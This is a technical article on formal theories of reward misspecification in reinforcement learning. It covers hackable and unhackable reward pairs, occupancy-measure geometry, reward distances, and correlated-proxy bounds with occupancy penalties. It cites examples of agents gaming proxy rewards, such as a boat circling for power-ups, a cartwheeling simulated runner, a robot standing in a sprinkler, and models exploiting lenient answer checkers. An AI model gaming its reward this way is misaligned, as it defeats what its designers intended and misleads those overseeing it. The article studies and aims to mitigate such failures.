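# Formal theories of reward misspecification and proxy optimization

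## True reward, proxy reward and the space of policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards. After the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's behavior to increase the total of later rewards. Sometimes the designer writes a formula for the reward. In chatbot training, a second model usually learns the reward from people's judgments of sample answers. Either way, the reward tends only to approximate what the designer wants. Reward misspecification is this mismatch, and proxy optimization is maximizing the approximate reward instead of the intended one.

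*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a racing game in which a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Researchers call such failures reward hacking. To study them mathematically, they use two reward functions. The true reward, written R, expresses what the designer wants. The proxy reward, written R̃, is the function that the training algorithm maximizes. Designers need a proxy because in practice nobody can write R down in full. Researchers assume that R exists and work out what follows from the differences between R and R̃.

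### Decision processes, policies and return

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Both sets are finite here. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward also depends only on these, and whether every goal can be expressed in that form is a separate question.

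A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. The return J of a policy is its expected discounted reward. In the normalized form that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, it reads

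J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on sum to 1, so the return is a weighted average of single-step rewards. Many papers leave out the factor (1 − γ), which multiplies every return by 1/(1 − γ) but doesn't change how policies compare.

### From policies to occupancy measures

Return is a nonlinear function of a policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent starts in a room and at each step either stays or leaves for good. Every step in the room earns 1, whichever action the agent takes, every step outside earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The policy is determined by the probability p of staying. After t steps the agent is still in the room with probability pᵗ, so the return, normalized by multiplying by 1 − γ, is 0.5/(1 − 0.5p). Always leaving gives 0.5 and always staying gives 1. Staying with probability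 0.5 gives about 0.67, whereas a linear function would give the midpoint, 0.75.

The cure is a change of variables, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains: describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … ]

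These shares are never negative and sum to 1, so μ is a probability distribution. One can picture it as stopping the agent at a random moment, with early moments likelier than late ones, and noting what it is doing. Swapping the order of the two sums, over time and over state-action pairs, turns the return into

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. This is the inner product of two lists of numbers. One list depends on the policy and the environment, the other only on the reward, and return is linear in each.

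In the room example, the occupancy measure has three entries: staying in the room, leaving it, and being outside. Always staying has occupancy (1, 0, 0) and always leaving has (0, 0.5, 0.5). Their midpoint is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with a return of exactly 0.75. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a policy that produces this midpoint, which stays with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The same division recovers a policy from any occupancy measure, except in states the agent never visits, where the choice of action makes no difference.

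### The polytope of policies

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy, because an agent has to arrive in a state before it can spend time there. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, set out the exact condition, a balance equation for each state:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the total time in state s, and the right side is the part due to starting there plus the discounted inflow from every state-action pair (s′, a′). For the room at the midpoint above, the equation is 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5.

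These equations and the requirement that no entry be negative are all linear, so together they define a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this polytope is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancies, which means that every policy's occupancy is a weighted average of them. The polytope lies in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Ten states with four actions each give 30 dimensions and about a million deterministic policies.

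A reward function is then a direction in this space. Return increases linearly along that direction and is constant on every plane perpendicular to it. Return is therefore highest at a corner of the polytope or on a face that includes corners, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. Linearity also means that a mixture of two policies can never have a higher return than both of them. A designer who values variety for its own sake would need a nonlinear objective, such as the entropy of the occupancy measure. Milosevic and Scherf study objectives of this kind.

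### When two rewards amount to the same thing

Each reward function orders the policies from lowest return to highest. Two reward functions are equivalent if they give the same ordering, and a proxy equivalent to the true reward is harmless however much their values differ. For example, doubling all rewards or adding 5 to each of them leaves the ordering unchanged.

Potential shaping is a less obvious case. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −Φ(s₁) from the second, which is discounted by γ, and so on until only −Φ(s₀) remains. A policy cannot influence its starting state, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

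In the room example, if the room has a potential of 2 and the outside has a potential of 0, the reward for staying falls from 1 to 0, the reward for leaving falls from 1 to −1, and being outside still earns 0. The original function rewards time in the room, while the new one only penalizes leaving. Yet the return from always staying drops from 1 to 0, the return from always leaving drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the return of every policy in between also drops by exactly 1.

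Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping as a safe way to add hints during training. They also showed that any other added term may make a bad policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the case of a bicycle-riding agent that learned to ride in circles because its bonus was not based on a potential. With a potential-based bonus, the agent gains nothing by circling because, ignoring discounting, it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

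Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a fixed environment two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if one can be converted into the other by a combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping and redistributing reward among possible next states without changing its expected value. Redistribution has no effect when the reward is written as R(s, a), the average over next states.

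A reward has |S| × |A| entries, but the polytope extends in only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The remaining |S| directions are perpendicular to it, one for each value of the potential, and the part of a reward that lies along them adds the same amount to every policy's return. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an added term preserves the ordering under every original reward if and only if all policies earn the same return from that term alone. Karwowski and colleagues accordingly compare two rewards by removing the perpendicular part of each and measuring the angle between what is left. The angle is zero if and only if the two rewards order policies identically. Comparing the tables entry by entry would be misleading, because the two tables for the room differ by as much as 2 in one entry even though the angle between them is zero.

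### Regret and distance from a reference policy

Regret is the difference in true return between the best available policy and a given policy π, J(π*, R) − J(π, R), where π* maximizes true return. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same quantity for occupancy measures and calls it the "suboptimality gap". In the room example, always leaving has a regret of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

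Later results also need a measure of how far training has moved a policy from a starting point. That starting point is the reference policy π₀, with occupancy measure μ₀. Two measures recur:

KL(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ μ(s, a) · ln( μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) )

χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ μ(s, a) · ( μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1 )

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among three actions and the new policy always takes one of them. The ratio for that action is 3, so the KL divergence is ln 3, about 1.10, and the chi-squared divergence is 2. With a thousand actions, the KL divergence rises to 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence to 999. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the KL penalty grows linearly with the log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. Both divergences are infinite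 if the new policy does something that the reference policy never does.

One can also apply either formula only to the action probabilities in each state. Over many steps, this can give a very different answer because small changes in action can lead to unfamiliar states. In a single-step problem, the two versions give the same answer.

### An example with three actions

The smallest problem that illustrates most of what follows has one state, one step and three actions, a, b and c. Because there is only one step, γ is 0 and the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The true reward is R = (0, 3, 1), the proxy reward is R̃ = (0, 2, 3), and the reference policy takes each action with probability 1/3. The proxy correctly ranks a lowest but reverses the order of b and c.

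The polytope here is a triangle. Its corners are the three deterministic policies, and the uniform policy sits at its center.

| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | True return | Proxy return | Regret | KL from uniform | Chi-squared from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Always b | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 2 |
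| Always c | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Halfway from uniform to c | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

Fully optimizing the proxy selects c, which has a true return of 1. Choosing an action at random gives 1.33 on average, and the best action, b, gives 3.

The proxy still partly agrees with the true reward. In a one-step problem, the average of a reward doesn't affect how policies rank. Subtracting it leaves (−1.33, 1.67, −0.33) for the true reward and (−1.67, 0.33, 1.33) for the proxy. The angle between these two directions is 60 degrees, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5 under the uniform policy.

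How an increase in proxy return affects true return depends on where the probability comes from. Moving a tenth of the probability from a to c raises the proxy return by 0.3 and the true return by 0.1. Moving a tenth from b to c raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.2. Because changes of the second kind exist, R and R̃ form what Skalse and colleagues call a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimize a proxy. They began with the narrower question of when raising the proxy lowers the true reward, which much of the later theory is also organized around.

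## Hackable and unhackable pairs of reward functions

### The definition

Take two reward functions R₁ and R₂ and a set of policies Π in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues call the two functions hackable if Π contains policies π and π′ with

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are hackable if the policy set Π contains policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. A pair can therefore be unhackable even if some switch raises the proxy return without changing the true return.

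Some pairs are obviously unhackable. Equivalent rewards rank policies in the same order. A trivial reward gives every policy in Π the same return, so it can't reverse another reward's ranking of two policies, but as a proxy it also gives the agent nothing to learn. It matters whether any other unhackable pairs exist, because a designer who found one would have a proxy that differs from the true reward and is still safe to maximize.

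The definition covers all pairs of policies in Π, including policies that training may never reach. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can predict well which policies a training run will find, and an unhackable proxy would be safe whichever policies training reached. Training often settles on a suboptimal policy, and performance may later improve abruptly. They cite an agent in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, that learned to turn cartwheels and outscored earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

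### A cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards for the cleaned rooms. A designer might simplify the reward by leaving out a room, or by ignoring how much more one room matters than another. The table lists rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

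| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | No | None |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to attic alone: proxy return rises from 0 to 1, true return falls from 2 to 1 |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | No | None |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes | From kitchen alone to attic and bedroom: proxy return rises from 1 to 2, true return falls from 3 to 2.5 |

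The designer can safely leave out the kitchen because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms. Leaving out the bedroom as well is unsafe, since the two omitted rooms together are worth more than the attic. Roughly, the omitted details together must matter no more than the least important detail the proxy keeps. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule that covers every case. In general, the designer has to compare every pair of sets of rooms under both rewards, which requires knowing the true reward.

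All eight of these policies are deterministic. If the robot may also act at random, even the proxy (1, 1, 0) becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.1, so switching to it raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

### The theorem for large sets of policies

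In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies Π contains an open subset, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on Π are equivalent on Π. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent can reach every state.

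The proof relies on return being linear in the occupancy measure. A policy in an open subset takes every action with positive probability, so it visits every state and is uniquely determined by its occupancy measure. Small changes to its action probabilities can then shift its occupancy measure in any direction within the polytope. The points with the same return under R₁ as this policy form a plane through its occupancy measure, and the points with the same return under R₂ form another. If the two planes differ, they divide the surrounding space into four wedges. In one wedge, the return is higher than the original policy's under R₁ and lower under R₂. Some policy in Π has an occupancy measure in that wedge, so the pair is hackable.

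An unhackable pair must therefore share the same plane, and the two returns increase in either the same direction or opposite directions. Opposite directions would make the pair hackable, because every gain under one reward would be a loss under the other. The directions must therefore be the same. Because return is linear, this holds throughout the polytope, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

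*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a second proof that works directly with action probabilities. It compares the gradients of the two returns, which are the directions in which a small policy change raises each return fastest. If the gradients at some policy point in different directions, a small step can raise one return and lower the other. If they point the same way at every policy in the open subset, the two rewards are equivalent.

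By the theorem, a pair of reward functions is unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies if and only if the two are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. In the abstract of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the conference version of the same paper, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write that two reward functions can be unhackable on this set only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent rewards, such as R and 2R. "Constant" also has to mean that all policies have the same return, not that the reward is the same for every state and action. In the example of the agent that can stay in a room or leave it, a reward of −1 for staying, −2 for leaving and 0 for being outside is trivial, because every policy has a return of −1.

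A designer might not worry about policies that a competent training algorithm would never produce, so Skalse and colleagues consider two smaller sets. One contains the policies whose return is within ε of the best, for some ε > 0. The other contains the policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, for some δ < 1. The theorem applies to both sets because each contains an open subset, however close ε is to 0 or δ to 1.

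### Finite sets of policies

The set of all deterministic policies is finite and contains no open subset. Skalse and colleagues prove that on a finite set, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof treats R₁ as a direction in occupancy space and gradually rotates it until it points the opposite way, which reverses every strict comparison between two policies. Because there are only finitely many of these comparisons, there is a first point at which one of them changes, and there the two policies tie. The reward function at that point has turned a strict comparison into a tie without reversing any other, so it is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it. The rotation must also avoid rewards that are trivial on Π, or the first tie might be among all the policies.

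Avoiding them is not always possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original theorem the condition that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a non-trivial reward must rank one higher, so it orders them either as R₁ does or in reverse. The correction is minor because most sets of policies satisfy the condition.

Whether a pair of reward functions is hackable depends on the set of policies, as the three-action problem with actions a, b and c and true reward R = (0, 3, 1) shows. Suppose the proxy is now (0, 1, 1), which correctly ranks a lowest but doesn't distinguish b from c.

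| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 0 |
| Always b | 1 | 3 |
| Always c | 1 | 1 |
| b with probability 0.9, a with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The proxy is unhackable among the three deterministic policies, but it becomes hackable when mixtures are included. Switching from the mixture in the last row to c raises the proxy return from 0.9 to 1 but cuts the true return from 2.7 to 1. That mixture is nearly deterministic, and its proxy return is within 0.1 of the maximum. Requiring policies to be even closer to deterministic or to the maximum proxy return would not prevent hacking, because a mixture could assign even less probability to a.

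If the set of available policies is infinite but has no open subset, a proxy can be hackable or unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of each. In the three-action problem, the proxy is unhackable if the agent can choose a or any mixture of b and c, but hackable if the agent can choose c or any mixture of a and b.

The result for finite sets is of limited use to a designer. It guarantees that an unhackable partner exists, but constructing one requires knowing the true reward and every policy in the set. Many training algorithms also adjust action probabilities gradually, so they pass through stochastic policies that may fall outside the finite set, even if they end at a deterministic one.

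### Simplification

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy like (0, 1, 1) a simplification. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on Π if it keeps every tie in R₁, reverses no strict comparison and turns at least one strict comparison into a tie. For the cleaning robot, (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2). The true reward (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0) are an unhackable pair, but the proxy is not a simplification because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen tie under the true reward and not under the proxy.

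Whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite set depends on two dimensions. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the occupancies of the policies differ. Let e be the number of independent directions among the differences between policies that tie under R₁. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

e ≤ d − 2

A simplification must keep the existing ties, which fixes e of the d dimensions in which a reward can vary. If only one dimension is left, every candidate is a multiple of R₁, which preserves the ordering, reverses it or makes all policies tie. With two dimensions left, one can rotate R₁ toward −R₁ as before and stop at the first new tie.

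For the three deterministic policies of the three-action problem, d is 2. The true reward (0, 3, 1) has no ties, so e is 0 and a simplification exists. For (0, 1, 1), e is 1 and no further simplification exists, since another tie would make all three policies equal. Skalse and colleagues state the condition using the occupancy vectors themselves instead of their differences. The three occupancy vectors here are independent, so a literal reading would wrongly imply that (0, 1, 1) has a non-trivial simplification.

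Another example uses an environment with states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1, in which each action leads to the state with the same number. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. The policy π₀₁ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and the other three deterministic policies follow the same notation. The four policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

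The number follows from the geometry. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) = 2 dimensions, so the four occupancies lie in a plane. As a reward turns through a full circle in this plane, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, and between these 12 ties lie 12 strict orderings. The other orderings are impossible because the returns always satisfy

J(π₁₀) + 3 J(π₀₁) = 2 J(π₀₀) + 2 J(π₁₁)

For example, no reward function can rank both π₀₁ and π₁₀ above both π₀₀ and π₁₁.

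Each of the 12 orderings lies between two ties, so only two of its six pairs of policies can tie without all four policies tying. In the ordering π₀₀ < π₀₁ < π₁₁ < π₁₀, for example, a reward of 0 and 3 for actions 0 and 1 in state 0, and of 2 and 1 in state 1, makes π₀₀ and π₀₁ tie and keeps the rest of the order. Another reward makes π₁₁ and π₁₀ tie. No non-trivial simplification makes π₀₁ and π₁₁ tie, even though they are adjacent. A designer therefore can't simply pick two policies that seem about equally good and ignore the difference between them.

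### How strict the definition is

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so swapping R₁ and R₂ changes nothing, although training maximizes only one of them. Counting only policy changes that raise the proxy return would leave the same pairs hackable, because whenever the rewards rank two policies in opposite order, switching from one of those policies to the other raises the proxy return.

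Training is more likely to find some of the policies that make a pair hackable than others. An agent that maximizes the proxy will probably never come across a complex policy with a low proxy return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. An agent may learn one early in training, which leads the designer to trust the proxy, and then lose true return as training continues.

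The definition also does not measure how many changes are harmful or how much harm they do. In the three-action problem, the earlier proxy (0, 2, 3) and the proxy (0, 3, 1.1), which overstates the value of c by 0.1, are both hackable. The angle between (0, 2, 3) and the true reward is 60 degrees. If all directions of change in the triangle of policies were equally likely, the share of proxy-raising changes that lower the true return would be a third. For (0, 3, 1.1), the angle is about 2 degrees and the share is about 1%. The largest possible loss of true return from a change that raises the proxy return is about 2.33 for (0, 2, 3) and 0.1 for (0, 3, 1.1).

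Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first claim, since a learned reward will hardly ever order all policies exactly as the true reward does. It doesn't establish the second, because (0, 3, 1.1) is hackable too and maximizing it selects the best action. They acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxies for several environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Their more modest practical advice is to use a learned reward to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate that policy before deploying it.

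The argument about narrow tasks has the same limits. If a designer writes a reward for one task and treats it as a proxy for human values in general, the two will rank some pair of policies differently. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can find those policies and how much true return it would lose.

### Weaker definitions

Skalse and colleagues suggest taking size into account by counting a disagreement only if the two policies' true returns differ by more than some ε, but they don't develop the idea. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar one for an agent that has the right reward but a wrong model of how its environment responds to actions. There, a disagreement counts only if the agent's model and the true one rank the two policies in opposite orders, and the policies' returns differ by more than ε under each model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and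 1, and the two models' next-state probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then no disagreement counts if 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ). At γ = 0.9, this means no disagreement can be larger than about 100δ, in returns not multiplied by 1 − γ.

The core of the argument carries over to rewards. If no policy's return differs by more than B between R₁ and R₂, then one policy cannot beat another by more than B under R₁ and lose to it by more than B under R₂, because the two differences add up to at most 2B. For the three-action proxy (0, 1, 1), the two opposing differences cannot both exceed ε = 0.5. Both equal 0.5 when one policy always takes c and the other chooses evenly between a and b. The first has the higher proxy return (1 against 0.5), and the second has the higher true return (1.5 against 1).

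Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a distance between reward functions. Like the angle that Karwowski and colleagues use, this distance d ignores differences that don't affect the ordering of policies. For a true reward R₁ and a proxy R₂, they prove that any switch of policy that doesn't lower the proxy return costs at most

U · d · (max J(π, R₁) − min J(π, R₁))

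in true return, where U is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound: some switch of this kind costs at least a fixed multiple of the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the range of true returns. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments, one such distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that doesn't take the environment's transitions into account.

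Likelihood is harder to build into a definition. Skalse and colleagues propose counting how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, but add that this would require assumptions about which policies training encounters. Later researchers have compared fewer policies. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the best policy. By this standard, the proxy (0, 2, 3) is misspecified and (0, 3, 1.1) is not. But the test covers only the policy that maximizes the proxy, which an actual training run may not reach.

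Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider only the policies that a language model passes through during training. The proxy reward is 1 if an automatic checker accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. The checker accepts all correct answers but also some wrong ones. On a single question, this proxy is unhackable among deterministic policies, as (0, 1, 1) was. It is hackable if policies can choose answers at random, because always giving a wrong answer that passes has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than giving a correct answer 90% of the time and a rejected one otherwise.

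Moya and colleagues ask when training itself moves from one policy to a later one with a higher acceptance rate and fewer correct answers. They model training as smooth gradient ascent on the acceptance rate p. With q as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the rate of correct answers is p(1 − q), and such a pair of policies occurs if and only if at some moment

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

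The left side is the rate at which accepted answers shift from correct to wrong, and the right side is the gain in correct answers from rising acceptance. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, correct answers fall from 40% to 36%. This test depends on the starting model and the training method as well as on the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues also use a starting point. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, then ask whether optimization lowers the true return below that policy's.

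## Reward hacking defined against a reference policy

### Two demands on a definition

An agent trained to maximize −R, the negative of the true reward, will get a low true return. Few people would call this reward hacking, because −R was never a reasonable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore want a definition that excludes such proxies. They also want it to specify how low the true return must fall to count as hacking, since a chatbot trained on a learned reward may write nonsense or merely mediocre answers.

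Earlier definitions don't meet these requirements. Strict unhackability rules out almost every proxy that differs from the true reward. Some researchers instead assume the proxy is within a fixed distance of the true reward for every state and action, but Laidlaw and colleagues find that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

They use a reference policy to meet both demands. Laidlaw explains in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that this policy represents the behavior the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behavior in the data from which a reward was learned. For example, a designer who wants shorter commutes might reward average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary human drivers.

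Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the state-action pairs that the reference policy π₀ visits, weighted by its occupancy measure μ₀. The correlation between the two rewards is

r = E[ (R̃(s, a) − J(π₀, R̃))/σ̃ · (R(s, a) − J(π₀, R))/σ ]

with the average taken over μ₀. If r is positive, R̃ is an r-correlated proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than π₀, and the proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes it does.

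In the three-action problem, actions a, b and c have true rewards of 0, 3 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. Under a uniform reference policy, the correlation r between the two rewards is 0.5. Maximizing the proxy means choosing c, which is reward hacking because c has a lower true return (1) than the reference policy (1.33).

The definition covers learned rewards as well as handwritten ones. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. The definition does not restrict the proxy in states the reference policy never visits.

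### A lower bound on true improvement

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues limits how much true return a policy π can lose while gaining proxy return. If π never does anything that π₀ never does, then

(J(π, R) − J(π₀, R))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ ‖ μ₀)) ]

The left side is the true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the proxy improvement, which the designer can measure. The second is the most that error in the proxy could contribute to that improvement.

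The second term comes from the proxy's error. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). So r times the true improvement is at least the proxy improvement minus this amount, and dividing by r gives the bound.

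In the three-action problem, both standard deviations are about 1.25.

| Policy | Proxy improvement | Largest possible error | Lower bound | Actual true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 1.07 | 1.22 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| b with probability 0.4, c with probability 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Always b | 0.27 | 1.22 | −1.91 | 1.34 |

The bound is positive for the mixture of b and c, so a designer who knew only the proxy and r could be sure that the mixture beats the reference policy. The designer could not be sure that b does, although b is the best action, because the true reward might have been (1, 0, 3), which also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy and makes b the worst action.

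Since the bound involves no knowledge of R beyond r, an algorithm can maximize it. Dropping the constants leaves the objective

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ²(μ ‖ μ₀), with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. It also lowers the maximum value of the bound, despite the factor 1/r. The bound can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this multiplier is 0.63 for r = 0.9, 0.27 for r = 0.5 and 0.05 for r = 0.1.

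The reference policy has a bound of exactly 0, so maximizing the bound exactly can't cause reward hacking, but it may not improve on the reference policy either. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where no policy has a positive bound, even though some policy improves both the proxy and true returns while staying in situations the reference policy already encounters. For every such r, they also construct an environment where maximizing the bound gives the best policy under the true reward. It is an empirical question which kind of environment a real task resembles.

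### Why the penalty applies to occupancy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on learned rewards. Developers usually add a KL penalty on changes to the chatbot's action probabilities. Over many steps, this penalty can stay small even when the states an agent visits change greatly.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with an environment that contains a room the agent can leave permanently. Each step in the room has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and each step outside has the reverse. The agent may instead start in one of two other states, where its actions have no effect and the two rewards agree. These states raise the overall correlation to r. Suppose γ is 0.99, the reference policy leaves the room with probability 1% at each step, and a new policy leaves with probability 2%. The chi-squared divergence between their action probabilities in the room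 is only 0.01, but when the agent starts in the room, the share of discounted time it spends there falls from a half to a third.

If γ is 0.999 and the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the divergence between action probabilities falls to 0.001, while the share of time in the room still drops from a half to about a third. The action penalty can therefore be made arbitrarily small without reducing the harm. The proof covers a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function used to scale them. The occupancy divergence doesn't vanish this way. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the chi-squared divergence between the time spent in each state is about 0.028. The lower bound on the change in true return is then −0.12, and the actual change is −0.08.

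A simulation of diabetes treatment shows the same effect. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The distinction disappears when a chatbot gives a single answer to a prompt, because the whole answer counts as one action. Treating each word fragment as an action doesn't change this for KL divergence, since only one sequence of fragments leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools.

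### Why chi-squared and not KL

A correlation limits the proxy's average squared error, so the error can still be very large on outputs the reference policy rarely produces. If all the error were concentrated on an output that the reference policy produces once in a million times, the error there would be about 1,000 standard deviations. A new policy that produces this output 1% of the time would then have an average error of about 10 standard deviations.

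The chi-squared divergence reflects this danger. The probability ratio is 10,000, so the output adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the chi-squared divergence (the square root of 100 is 10), but only 0.01 × ln 10,000, or about 0.09, to the KL divergence. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large loss of true return, which matters most when the errors are heavy-tailed.

### The experiments

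Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalties in five environments:

- In a traffic simulation, the true reward is based on commute time and the proxy on average speed. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The reference policy imitates a mix of handwritten and actual government strategies.
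- In the diabetes simulation, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The reference policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.
- In a chatbot experiment, a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward and one with 70 million parameters is the proxy. The reference policy is the chatbot before reinforcement learning.
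- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time.

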